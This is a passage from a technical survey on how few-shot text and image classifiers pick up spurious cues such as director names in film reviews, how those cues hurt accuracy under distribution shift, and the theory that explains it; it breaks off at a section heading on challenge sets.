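# Spurious correlations in few-shot classifiers and their effect under distribution shift

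## Few-shot classifiers, spurious correlations and distribution shift

A few-shot classifier learns to sort inputs into classes from few labelled examples, usually between one and a few hundred per class. This is useful where labels are scarce or expensive. It works because a large network has already learned most of what it needs from a great deal of other data, so the labels are needed only to identify which of the many distinctions it can make is the relevant one.

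In a small sample, though, many properties correlate with the labels, including some that have nothing to do with the class. These irrelevant matches are called spurious correlations. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that learns "bird" from a photograph of a bird on a tree branch. If it relies on the branch to identify birds, it fails on birds standing in a field. Such failures appear under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on.

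A few-shot task with K labelled examples per class is called a K-shot task. The classifier learns from these examples, which form the support set, and is tested on a separate query set. For example, learning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using eight labelled reviews of each kind is an eight-shot task with two classes.

### Four ways to build a classifier from few labels

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on the support set and can update all its weights. The pretrained part, the encoder, turns a review into a vector, and a small classifier, the head, turns that vector into a label. In the simplest version, the head is new and its weights start at random. For RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to fill in missing words, a two-class head adds 2,048 weights, which is a lot to learn from 16 reviews.

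Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, compared this with a version that needs no new head. They appended "It was ___." to each review and let the model fill the blank, counting "great" as positive and "terrible" as negative. If $h$ is the encoder's vector at the blank and $w$ holds the weights the model already has for each word, then

$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_{\text{great}} \cdot h}}{e^{w_{\text{great}} \cdot h} + e^{w_{\text{terrible}} \cdot h}}.$$

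With 16 labelled examples per class, the new head reached 81.4% accuracy on a standard review-sentiment task and the fill-in-the-blank prompt reached 92.7%, averaged over five random samples. When Gao and colleagues swapped the two label words, so that "terrible" stood for positive, the prompt version fell to 83.2%. Much of its advantage therefore came from what the model already associated with the words. These figures are out of date as a measure of language models. They also come from tests on data from the same source as the training examples, so they don't show which cues either version used.

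A method that needs less compute freezes the encoder and trains only the head, often a logistic regression on the encoder's vectors. When the vectors are a language model's internal activations, this classifier is called a probe. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) treats freezing as the simplest way to stop fine-tuning from distorting what a model's word vectors mean. Freezing protects only the encoder, so a head trained on 16 frozen vectors can still rely on the wrong property.

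It is also possible to do without trained weights for the new task altogether. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) introduced a classifier that averages the support vectors of each class and assigns a query to the class with the nearest average:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{class } k} f(x_i), \qquad p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\, c_k)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d(f(x),\, c_j)}},$$

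where $f$ is the encoder and $d$ a distance. The method is still in use; *IPEC* (2026) builds on it. Averaging has a convenient effect on accidents, since a property that only one of eight positive reviews has shrinks to an eighth of its strength in the average. A property that all eight share survives at full strength, whether or not it has anything to do with liking the film.

In-context learning places the labelled examples in a language model's prompt, followed by the query, and uses the model's continuation as the label. The model's weights do not change. GPT-3, which made the method famous in 2020, took up to 32 examples this way.

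The usual head or probe is a discriminative classifier, which models the label given the input. A generative classifier models the input given each label, then applies Bayes' rule to infer the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) proposes this design as a remedy for spurious correlations. A hybrid model combines two models trained differently, or two training objectives.

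### Core features and spurious cues

Suppose the 16 reviews come from an online archive that covers only films directed by Steven Spielberg, which its reviewers mostly like, and action films starring Steven Seagal, which they mostly dislike. Words such as "enjoyable" and "boring" are core features because they are part of what makes a review positive or negative, and they predict the label wherever the classifier is used. The two names are spurious cues, which match the label in the training data but do not define the class.

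The names come from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), which fitted a simple word-count classifier to 10,662 labelled review sentences. The classifier gave "Spielberg" a strongly positive weight, as it did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", and gave "Seagal" a more negative weight than "failure". This is an old result from a full-size corpus, so it shows only that such cues exist in review data.

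Wang and Culotta separated genuine from spurious words by asking what happens to the label when one word replaces another in a similar context. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" in a sentence about smooth direction leaves the sentence positive, but replacing "refreshing" with "rare" in "it's refreshing to see a movie that" may well flip the label. Human annotators who sorted words into these two categories agreed on about 96% of them.

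The distinction is less clear than that figure suggests. Zheng and colleagues call an attribute spurious if some examples of the class have it and others lack it. This definition works for tree branches, but it would also make "boring" spurious, since many negative reviews never use the word. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) defines core attributes as those that are always part of the object, and acknowledges that even its more formal version is incomplete. Negation in text is a harder case. A review's label depends on the word "not", since deleting it from "not boring" reverses the verdict, yet "not" alone isn't evidence of a bad review. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features of this sort from those that are irrelevant to the label, because a classifier should ignore a director's name but must account for a negation.

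Counting correlations also doesn't show which ones are spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would not change the label, and that a word can be uncorrelated with the label even when changing it would. Nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree, so someone who knows the domain has to decide which correlations are a threat. That decision is easy for the names in the film archive, but other cases will be less clear, and results on spurious cues depend on how they are judged.

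### Chance cues and inherited cues

A spurious cue can enter a sample of 16 reviews by two routes, and the route determines whether an ordinary test will catch it.

Suppose the word "screenplay" occurs in five of the eight positive reviews and none of the negative ones, although it is equally common in both across the archive. The word is then a chance cue, one that matches the labels only because of which examples were sampled. In a sample of 16 other reviews, the match will probably disappear, though some other word may take its place. If 90% of the archive's Spielberg reviews are positive and 90% of its Seagal reviews are negative, the names are an inherited cue, because the correlation is present throughout the source and almost any sample will reproduce it. A counterexample is a review in which the cue points to the wrong label, such as a negative review of a Spielberg film. With these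 proportions, a sample of 16 contains fewer than two counterexamples on average.

On fresh reviews from the same archive, any weight the classifier puts on "screenplay" produces errors and lowers its score, because the word appears in good and bad reviews alike. The names are still predictive. A rule that uses only the name gets 90% of the fresh reviews right, so a classifier that would get 80% from tone alone scores higher if it also uses the name. Using the name does harm only when the reviews come from a different source. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguished overfitting features, which fail on new data from the same source, from shortcut features, which work on that data but fail on data from elsewhere. The features a designer intends the classifier to use work on both.

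Wang and Culotta measured the benefit of removing suspected cue words from a classifier, again on their full-size corpus. The classifier's score rose by up to 20% on counterexamples but fell by about 20% on reviews where the cue pointed to the correct label. Because there were more of these reviews than counterexamples, the overall score fell, and selecting a classifier by ordinary test accuracy would have favored the one that kept the cue.

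A chance cue is easy to detect only if there are labels left over for testing. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 16 held-out reviews has a standard error of 10 percentage points, enough to hide a substantial loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues used a development set no larger than the training set, because a bigger one would in effect provide extra labels, and repeated each experiment on five random samples. Large differences in results between samples suggest chance cues, though unstable training can also cause such differences.

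More labels from the same archive would reduce the spurious cues that arise by chance, but not those inherited from the archive itself. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists sampling noise and the over-representation of some groups as separate origins of spurious correlations, and only sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows. Geirhos and colleagues likewise noted that even very large datasets contain systematic biases.

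### Domain shift and subpopulation shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. It treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. If $P_d$ is the distribution of data in domain $d$, the training data follow $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$ and the test data follow $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$, with different weights $q$.

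Under domain shift, the test domains are absent from the training data. One WILDS task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In the film example, the classifier would move from the archive to a newspaper whose critics write in a different style about different directors. Koh and colleagues call the problem of handling this kind of shift domain generalization.

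Under subpopulation shift, the domains stay the same but their proportions change. Wang and Culotta give the example of Spielberg making a bad film, after which negative reviews of his films, once rare, become common. Koh and colleagues trained a land-use classifier on satellite images from a dataset of 523,846 images. It classified 55.3% of test images from the Americas correctly, but only 32.8% of those from Africa. Someone who used the same classifier only on African images would therefore see the lower accuracy. The task also involves a domain shift, because the test images come from later years than the training images. Such combinations of the two shifts are common.

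### Measures

In-distribution accuracy is measured on new data from the training source, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data from a shifted source. The gap is the first minus the second. Few-shot studies now report all three. For example, *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark of sound classification with one or five labelled examples per class, found that the gap widens as the correlation between sound and background gets stronger.

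A gap appears only when someone has data from a shifted source. To expose an inherited cue within a single source, researchers can split the test set into one group for each combination of cue and label. Here is a made-up result for the film classifier on 1,000 fresh reviews from the archive.

| Group | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, Spielberg | 450 | 435 | 96.7% |
| Negative, Seagal | 450 | 435 | 96.7% |
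| Negative, Spielberg (counterexamples) | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Positive, Seagal (counterexamples) | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The average accuracy of 90% does not limit how far accuracy can fall under distribution shift, because the 900 correct answers could include all 100 counterexamples or none of them. If half the reviews in a new source are counterexamples and accuracy within each group stays the same, the classifier scores 63.3%, a drop of 26.7 points.

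Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, 30% in the table. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found real gaps of this size between average and worst-group accuracy. A network trained on 162,770 celebrity photographs to recognise blond hair averaged 94.8% but scored 41.1% on its worst group; only 1,387 of the training photographs showed blond men. Another, trained on 4,795 pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, averaged 97.3% but scored 60.0% on its worst group. Both are historical results from full-size training sets. The measure is still in use, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses the same groups and the same target. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still describes it as a common problem that high averages conceal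 unacceptable results on subgroups.

The measure has two practical drawbacks. Someone must know the cue to form the groups, and small groups give noisy estimates. For example, an accuracy of 30% on 50 reviews has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues use a related measure for few-shot work, the accuracy of the worst class in each task, averaged over many tasks. Scoring it requires no group labels, but it reflects a spurious cue only if the query set consists of suitable counterexamples.

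Effective robustness corrects for the fact that better classifiers tend to do better everywhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy for ordinary models, and scored each new model by its height above the curve:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{out}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}).$$

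If ordinary models with 85% in-distribution accuracy usually get 70% on the shifted data, a model that gets 85% and 74% has an effective robustness of 4 points. A method that only lowers in-distribution accuracy can still score well on this measure, so the same work also uses relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that the method causes.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that training image classifiers on a random subset of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, lowers their accuracy but leaves their effective robustness unchanged. On the shifts tested, the models were about as accurate as their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. These subsets are still much larger than a set of 16 reviews, and whether the pattern holds with so few labels would need to be tested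 separately.

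## Theory: why a small sample favours spurious cues

A spurious cue can mislead a few-shot classifier because no example in the sample contradicts it. Elementary probability shows how often this happens, and the frequency differs between chance cues and inherited cues. Most of the theory deals with the harder question of why a classifier keeps using a cue when its sample contains counterexamples.

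### How many words match by accident

Take a word that occurs in 10% of film reviews, good and bad alike, and a sample of 16 positive and 16 negative reviews. The word looks like a marker of the positive class if it turns up in at least three positive reviews and no negative ones. The first of these has probability

$$1 - 0.9^{16} - 16(0.1)(0.9^{15}) - 120(0.1^2)(0.9^{14}) \approx 0.211,$$

and the second has probability $0.9^{16} \approx 0.185$. Multiplying them gives about 0.039. A vocabulary with 1,000 such words therefore yields about 39 false markers of the positive class, and as many of the negative class. This average holds even if the words tend to occur together, though in that case some samples will have far more false markers than others.

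There are also genuine markers, but fewer of them. Suppose the vocabulary includes 20 words like "enjoyable", each found in 15% of positive reviews and 3% of negative ones. Each has a 27% chance of showing the same pattern, so about five will. A list of every word with this pattern would contain roughly 44 words, 39 of them worthless.

With a larger sample of 64 reviews per class, the expected number of false markers falls to about one per 1,000 words, because a word that occurs in 10% of reviews is almost never missing from all 64. Weaker accidental imbalances remain, but they are less likely to make a classifier rely on any single word.

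### How often counterexamples are missing

The effect of an inherited cue depends on whether the sample includes any counterexamples. If the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, a sample of $n$ examples across both classes contains none with probability $0.9^n$. This probability is 0.43 for 8 examples, 0.19 for 16 and 0.03 for 32.

In a sample with no counterexamples, the directors' names from the film archive predict the reviews' labels perfectly. Tone does too if it is clear enough, so the labels give no reason to prefer one cue over the other. Any preference has to come from the encoder, the training procedure or a person who knows that names shouldn't matter.

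A sample needs 29 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample to a cue that is 90% reliable, and 299 if the cue is 99% reliable. Even then, a single counterexample looks much like a labelling mistake, so researchers have to measure how much extra labelled examples help a real classifier.

### A test for suspicious words, and why small samples pass it

One response is to audit the training data for words that predict the label too well. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) based such an audit on the strong premise that no single word should reveal the label, because, they argued, understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning. "Amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They defined a competency problem as one in which, for two classes, $p(y \mid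 x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$, so any departure from 0.5 counts as spurious, even for "amazing".

Gardner and colleagues modelled how real data come to depart from this ideal. A person draws reviews from a source that satisfies the premise. Whenever a negative review contains a certain word, the person discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the collected reviews that contain the word, the positive share is then

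$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If the person discards two out of three such reviews, this comes to 75%. The formula doesn't contain the number of reviews, so collecting more of them in the same way doesn't change the bias.

To detect the bias, Gardner and colleagues compared the observed share $\hat p$ with 0.5, using the statistic

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}} = 2\sqrt{n}\,(\hat p - 0.5),$$

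where $n$ is now the number of times the word occurs. A word with 75% label agreement gives $z = 2$ at 16 occurrences and $z = 10$ at 400. The bias is equally strong in both cases, but the evidence for it is much stronger in the second.

An audit must also correct for the number of words tested. At a significance level of 1%, testing 10,000 harmless words would flag about 100 of them. Gardner and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words. For 10,000 words, this raises the required $z$ to about 4.75 in their one-sided test. A word with 75% agreement then needs about 91 occurrences, or about 96 in a two-sided test. A word found in 10% of reviews would occur 96 times in about 960 reviews, but only about three times in a 16-shot sample with two classes.

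The test can miss even a perfect cue. If a name appears in all 16 positive reviews and no negative ones, then $\hat p = 1$ and $z = \sqrt{16} = 4$, which is below the threshold. A test that also counted the negative reviews without the name would detect this cue, but it would still miss one with 75% agreement. The normal approximation behind $z$ is also poor at such small counts.

Artefacts are therefore harder to detect in small datasets. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, which has about 550,000 training pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They found many fewer artefacts in a random 24% of the data than in the full set. They took this as support for their result that larger datasets are more likely to have artefacts, but their definition of an artefact requires the bias to be statistically detectable. Random subsampling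 makes a bias harder to detect without making it any weaker on average, so finding no artefacts in 32 reviews is almost no evidence that the reviews are free of bias. Choosing one suspect word in advance helps, because a test of a single word needs no correction for multiple testing and can detect 75% agreement with the label from about 22 occurrences.

Classifiers can learn these weaker correlations too. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a language model fine-tuned on SNLI and compared the 50 words most strongly associated with each label against the 50 least associated. The model's probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the most strongly associated words. For a model fine-tuned on RTE, a similar task with about 2,500 training pairs, the difference was 2.2 points. These results come from older models and full-size training sets, and Gardner and colleagues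 acknowledged that single-word inputs are unnatural.

### Objections to the premise

The arithmetic of the $z$-test is sound whether or not one accepts the premise, but critics dispute whether a word that fails the test is a problem.

Eisenstein objected that the premise treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with praise. The correlation with "pizza" could reverse in new data from reviewers who dislike pizza, but the one with "amazing" would survive most shifts because it is hard to imagine reviewers who use the word as a criticism.

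He also showed how unlikely it is that every word would be uninformative. In his toy grammar, a writer can praise food with "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing", and criticise it with "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". "Isn't" carries no information about the label only if it appears equally often in praise and criticism, and the same is true of "delicious". Both conditions hold only if exactly half of all sentences contain a negation, and a larger grammar adds more conditions of this kind. Eisenstein concluded that a correlation between a word and the label is necessary but not sufficient for the word to be a spurious cue in the causal sense, so on this view the audit produces only a list of candidates.

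Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, considered what would happen if a dataset were balanced until no single word predicted the label. In their toy training set of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a classifier can still fit the set by memorising the four word pairs. It will then misclassify "not very good", which contains "very good". Balancing word pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but also the only information in the four reviews. If the longest text in a dataset has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words leaves nothing to learn.

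Schwartz and Stanovsky also questioned whether such balance is desirable. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so. They suggested moving from large-scale fine-tuning to zero-shot and few-shot methods. This would give a classifier less chance to pick up weak correlations from a big training set. However, it would not protect the classifier from a strong inherited cue, and the counts above show that chance cues would become more common.

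*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* argues that features like the word "not" are common in language tasks and that neither criterion is right for them, because they should be informative and a classifier's output should change when they do. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Mathematical models avoid the problem by stipulating which inputs are core features and which are cues.

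### Max-margin geometry

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers use a cue even when they don't need it. They considered only tasks that should be easy, in which the core features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every domain. The cue takes one of two values, $+B$ or $-B$, and is independent of the core features given the label. The classifier is linear and receives the core features and the cue as separate inputs, so it could ignore the cue by giving it zero weight.

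In the simplest such task there is one core feature, equal to the label $y = \pm 1$. The cue equals $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. A max-margin classifier chooses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It minimises $w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{cue}}^2$ subject to

$$w_{\text{core}} + B\,w_{\text{cue}} \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{core}} - B\,w_{\text{cue}} \ge 1,$$

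where the second condition comes from the counterexamples. The solution is $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{cue}} = 0$. The classifier ignores the cue completely, however rare the counterexamples are, as long as the sample contains one.

If the sample contains no counterexamples, the second condition disappears and the solution becomes $w_{\text{core}} = 1/(1+B^2)$ and $w_{\text{cue}} = B/(1+B^2)$. With $B = 1$, the classifier weights the core feature and the cue equally, so a counterexample gets a score of zero. For a cue with 90% agreement, 43% of samples of 8 contain no counterexamples.

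Real classifiers use spurious cues even when their training data contain many counterexamples, so this explanation is incomplete. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to how examples vary. On images of handwritten digits, they observed that separating the classes using core features alone requires larger weights as the training set grows. They suspected, but didn't prove, that this happens because larger sets include more rare and difficult examples. The counterexamples are a small group, so they need smaller weights than the full set does. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew.

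A small example shows the effect. Give each review a tone score between −1 and 1 whose sign always matches the label, and code the director's name as +1 or −1. Suppose that among the reviews where the name agrees with the label, the faintest has a tone of 0.2 in the right direction. There are only two counterexamples, one in each class, and both have a tone of full strength. The conditions are then

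$$0.2\,w_{\text{tone}} + w_{\text{name}} \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{tone}} - w_{\text{name}} \ge 1.$$

A classifier that used only tone would need $w_{\text{tone}} = 5$, with a squared norm of 25. The max-margin classifier also uses the name, with $w_{\text{tone}} = 5/3$ and $w_{\text{name}} = 2/3$, which gives a squared norm of about 3.2. It classifies every training review correctly, including both counterexamples, but it will misclassify any new counterexample whose tone is weaker than 0.4.

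Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into a general bound. Let $\rho$ be the norm needed to fit the counterexamples from core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the examples that way. With $B = 1$, the weight on the cue satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

When counterexamples are as hard to fit as the whole set, $\rho = 1$ and the cue gets no weight. When $\rho = 1/16$, the cue gets a weight of at least 0.5, and reversing the cue lowers an example's score by at least 1, enough to eliminate the margin.

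The lower bound is positive only when $\rho$ is below 1/4, which limits what it can establish for small samples. If the squared norm grew in proportion to the number of examples, two counterexamples among 16 would give $\rho \approx 0.35$ and the bound would be negative. A few-shot classifier could still rely on the cue, as the one above does, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

### Slow gradient descent

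Gradient descent creates a second problem, even in the simplest task with at least one counterexample, where the max-margin classifier ignores the cue. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss approaches the max-margin solution if training continues forever, but real training stops after a finite number of steps.

The weights start at zero, so every example has the same loss and the first update follows the average of $y$ times the input. That average is 1 for the core feature and $pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$ for the cue. With $p = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, the cue has 80% as much weight as the core feature after the first update.

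Later updates correct this only slowly. As the classifier becomes confident, its losses shrink and so do its updates. For the exponential loss $e^{-y\,w \cdot x}$, continuous-time gradient descent leads to

$$w_{\text{cue}} \to \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} \approx \ln\!\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;t\right),$$

where $t$ is training time. The weight on the cue never shrinks back to zero. It only becomes relatively less important as the other weight grows, and a logarithm grows very slowly. With $p = 0.9$, the ratio of the two weights falls to 0.1 at about $t = 10^5$, and to 0.05 at about $t = 6 \times 10^9$.

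In this task every score still has the right sign, because the core feature always appears at full strength. The classifier starts to make mistakes when the core feature is weak or the cue is stronger than it was in training. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ for any of their easy tasks without a geometric skew, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. They call this a statistical skew.

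To separate the effect of the training process from the geometric skew in a neural network, they made two copies of a set of images, with a coloured line that agreed with the label in only the first copy. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifiers can fit the data or the norm they need to do so, so any extra reliance on the line must come from the training process. The network trained on the duplicated data was more vulnerable when the line changed. The training set had 455,000 images, and even the 5,000 distinct ones are far more than a few-shot task would have.

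Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, later found that networks trained with larger update steps relied less on spurious cues across many datasets. They traced the effect to counterexamples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The continuous-time analysis can't represent this effect of step size because its steps are infinitely small. The 2025 experiments used full-size training sets, including the 162,770 celebrity photographs and 4,795 bird pictures, so they don't show that a larger step would help with 16 reviews.

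### Memorisation in models with spare capacity

Nagarajan and colleagues assumed that the core features predict the label perfectly. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where the core features are noisy and the model is overparameterised, with enough parameters to fit every training example. Few-shot classifiers are nearly always overparameterised. For example, a head with 2,048 weights can fit 16 reviews whatever their labels are.

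They first trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs, giving each combination of label and gender equal total weight. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly and had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%. Logistic regression showed the same pattern when trained on random projections of a frozen network's vectors for the bird pictures. Its best worst-group accuracy was 73.4%, with 90 projections, and no overparameterised version exceeded 57.6%. Both are historical results from large training sets, though the second design resembles a frozen encoder with a small head.

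Sagawa and colleagues explained this by counting how many examples a classifier has to memorise. In their linear model, each input contains a core feature, a cue and a long vector of random noise. The noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so a classifier can correct its score on one training example by adding weight along that example's noise vector, without affecting the others. Each correction increases the norm of the weights, and training favours the weights with the smallest norm that fit the data.

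In a sample of 32 reviews from the film archive, the name is right 90% of the time and tone 80%. A classifier that relies on the name has to memorise about three counterexamples, while one that relies on tone has to memorise about six. The name-based classifier has the smaller norm, so training favours it. In general, the squared norm of a cue-based solution grows with the number of counterexamples, while that of a core-based solution grows with the size of the whole training set. A model without spare capacity can't memorise anything, so relying on the cue would leave it with large errors on the counterexamples, provided they carry enough weight in training.

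Under the formal theorem, a sufficiently overparameterised classifier gets at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong. The theorem requires at least 100 counterexamples and at most one counterexample per 2,001 examples, which means a training set of more than 200,000. The counting argument doesn't depend on these numbers, but the theorem doesn't apply to a sample of 32.

Sagawa and colleagues also found a remedy that suits large datasets. They discarded photographs at random until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the training set, or about 5,500 images. An overparameterised network trained on these reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Giving the rare groups more weight had failed because, once a linear model can fit every training example, the weights no longer affect which solution it converges to. Discarding examples is much less practical in few-shot learning,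 where a sample of 16 reviews with one counterexample in each class would shrink to four.

### Sample size in regression theory

Newer theory explicitly includes the number of training examples. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) considered inputs with a core part and a spurious part, such as a boat and the blue background behind it. They measured reliance on the spurious part by replacing the boat with an unrelated object and calculating how strongly the model's output still varied with the original label.

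For ordinary linear regression with at least as many examples as inputs, this reliance is zero on average, because the model recovers the true weights apart from errors caused by label noise. A ridge penalty adds $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the weights to the loss. Spreading weight over correlated inputs reduces this penalty, so some weight moves from the boat to the background. Under certain conditions, including a training set much larger than the number of inputs, the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest in-distribution error lies in the range where reliance on the cue still increases with $\lambda$. Tuning $\lambda$ on held-out data from the same source would therefore select a model that uses the cue.

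An overparameterised model behaves as if it had such a penalty even when nobody adds one. Bombari and Mondelli proved this for a network whose first layer is random and fixed. With $d$ core inputs, $d$ spurious inputs, $n$ examples and no explicit penalty, the network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = c\,\frac{2d}{n},$$

where $c$ depends on how nonlinear the network's activation function is. In one of their simulations, with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, $\tilde\lambda$ was about 0.05. By the formula, 200 examples would raise it to about 0.5.

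As the sample shrinks, reliance on the cue rises only up to a point. In the simulated data, it rose until the penalty reached about 1 and then fell, because a very large penalty pushes all the model's outputs towards zero. Such a model depends less on the background only because it barely responds to anything. The proof requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so applying it to 32 examples and a vector of 1,024 numbers is an extrapolation.

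### When the cue is simpler than the class

In all the models so far, the core feature is as simple as the cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where the core feature is more complex. The label depends on whether two yes/no inputs differ, a function known as XOR. Neither input predicts the label alone, which is the condition Gardner and colleagues set for individual words. A third input is a cue that agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

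LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a two-layer neural network by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one random batch of examples at a time. The cue correlates with the label by itself, so it moves the weights in a consistent direction from the first step. The XOR pattern's initial effect on the weights is smaller by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. Both sets of weights then grow exponentially, but those for the cue are already much larger.

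Next, the cue begins to suppress the pattern. Once the network classifies most examples confidently by the cue, those examples have losses close to zero and contribute almost nothing to further updates. The counterexamples still have large losses, but there are too few of them to change the outcome. If their share shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on counterexamples. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn XOR if the cue were absent.

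When counterexamples make up a constant share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified analysis of one neuron, but no full proof. In that analysis, the core weights grow at a rate of

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The rate is about 0.40 when one example in ten is a counterexample and 0.09 when one in a hundred is. In the simulations, with 100 inputs and a large enough share of counterexamples, some neurons began to learn the XOR pattern around step 500, after the network had seen 2.5 million examples, while others kept the cue.

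This model suggests that a complex class is at a disadvantage early in training, which matters for fine-tuning runs that stop after a few steps. It isn't a theory of small samples, because every batch consists of new examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise found that, in linear networks, a cue becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label gets stronger.

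### What pretraining changes

None of these models includes a pretrained encoder. They assume inputs in which the core features and the cue are already identified, then fit a linear classifier to those inputs or to random features of them, or train a small network from scratch.

The closest match is a frozen encoder with a logistic regression head. The head is linear, has more weights than examples, and moves towards the max-margin solution during training. But the encoder mixes tone and the director's name into the same vector instead of giving each its own number, which breaks the assumption of separate inputs in Nagarajan and colleagues' proofs. The results also depend on how the head is trained. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative alternative, estimates the average and spread of each class instead of searching for a separating line, so the max-margin argument does not apply.

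The theory fits the other methods less well. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, while the gradient-descent analysis assumes that the weights start at zero. For example, when a prompt asks the model to fill in "great" or "terrible", the classifier favours tone before it has seen any labels. In-context learning does not update the weights for the new task, so neither the norm of the weights nor the speed of gradient descent explains which cue the model picks up from its prompt.

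In the simplest task, pretraining would have to lower $B$, the strength of the cue relative to the core feature, to make the classifier rely less on the cue. If the sample contains no counterexample, the cue supplies a fraction $B^2/(1+B^2)$ of the max-margin classifier's score. An encoder that represents tone five times as strongly as names has $B = 0.2$, and the cue supplies 4% of the score. One that represents names twice as strongly as tone has $B = 2$, and the cue supplies 80%. The same 16 reviews could therefore produce a reliable classifier with one encoder and a useless one with another. The theory does not give $B$ for any real encoder, and testing whether a classifier relies on the name or the tone requires reviews in which the two disagree.

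## Test sets that contradict the cue: fine-tuned language models

A challenge set is a collection of test examples in which a suspected cue is always present but often points to the wrong label. Researchers train a classifier on ordinary data, then compare its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the right label with its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong one. A large gap suggests the classifier relies on the cue. For fine-tuned language models, the most studied cue is lexical overlap, the extent to which two sentences share words.

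### HANS and PAWS

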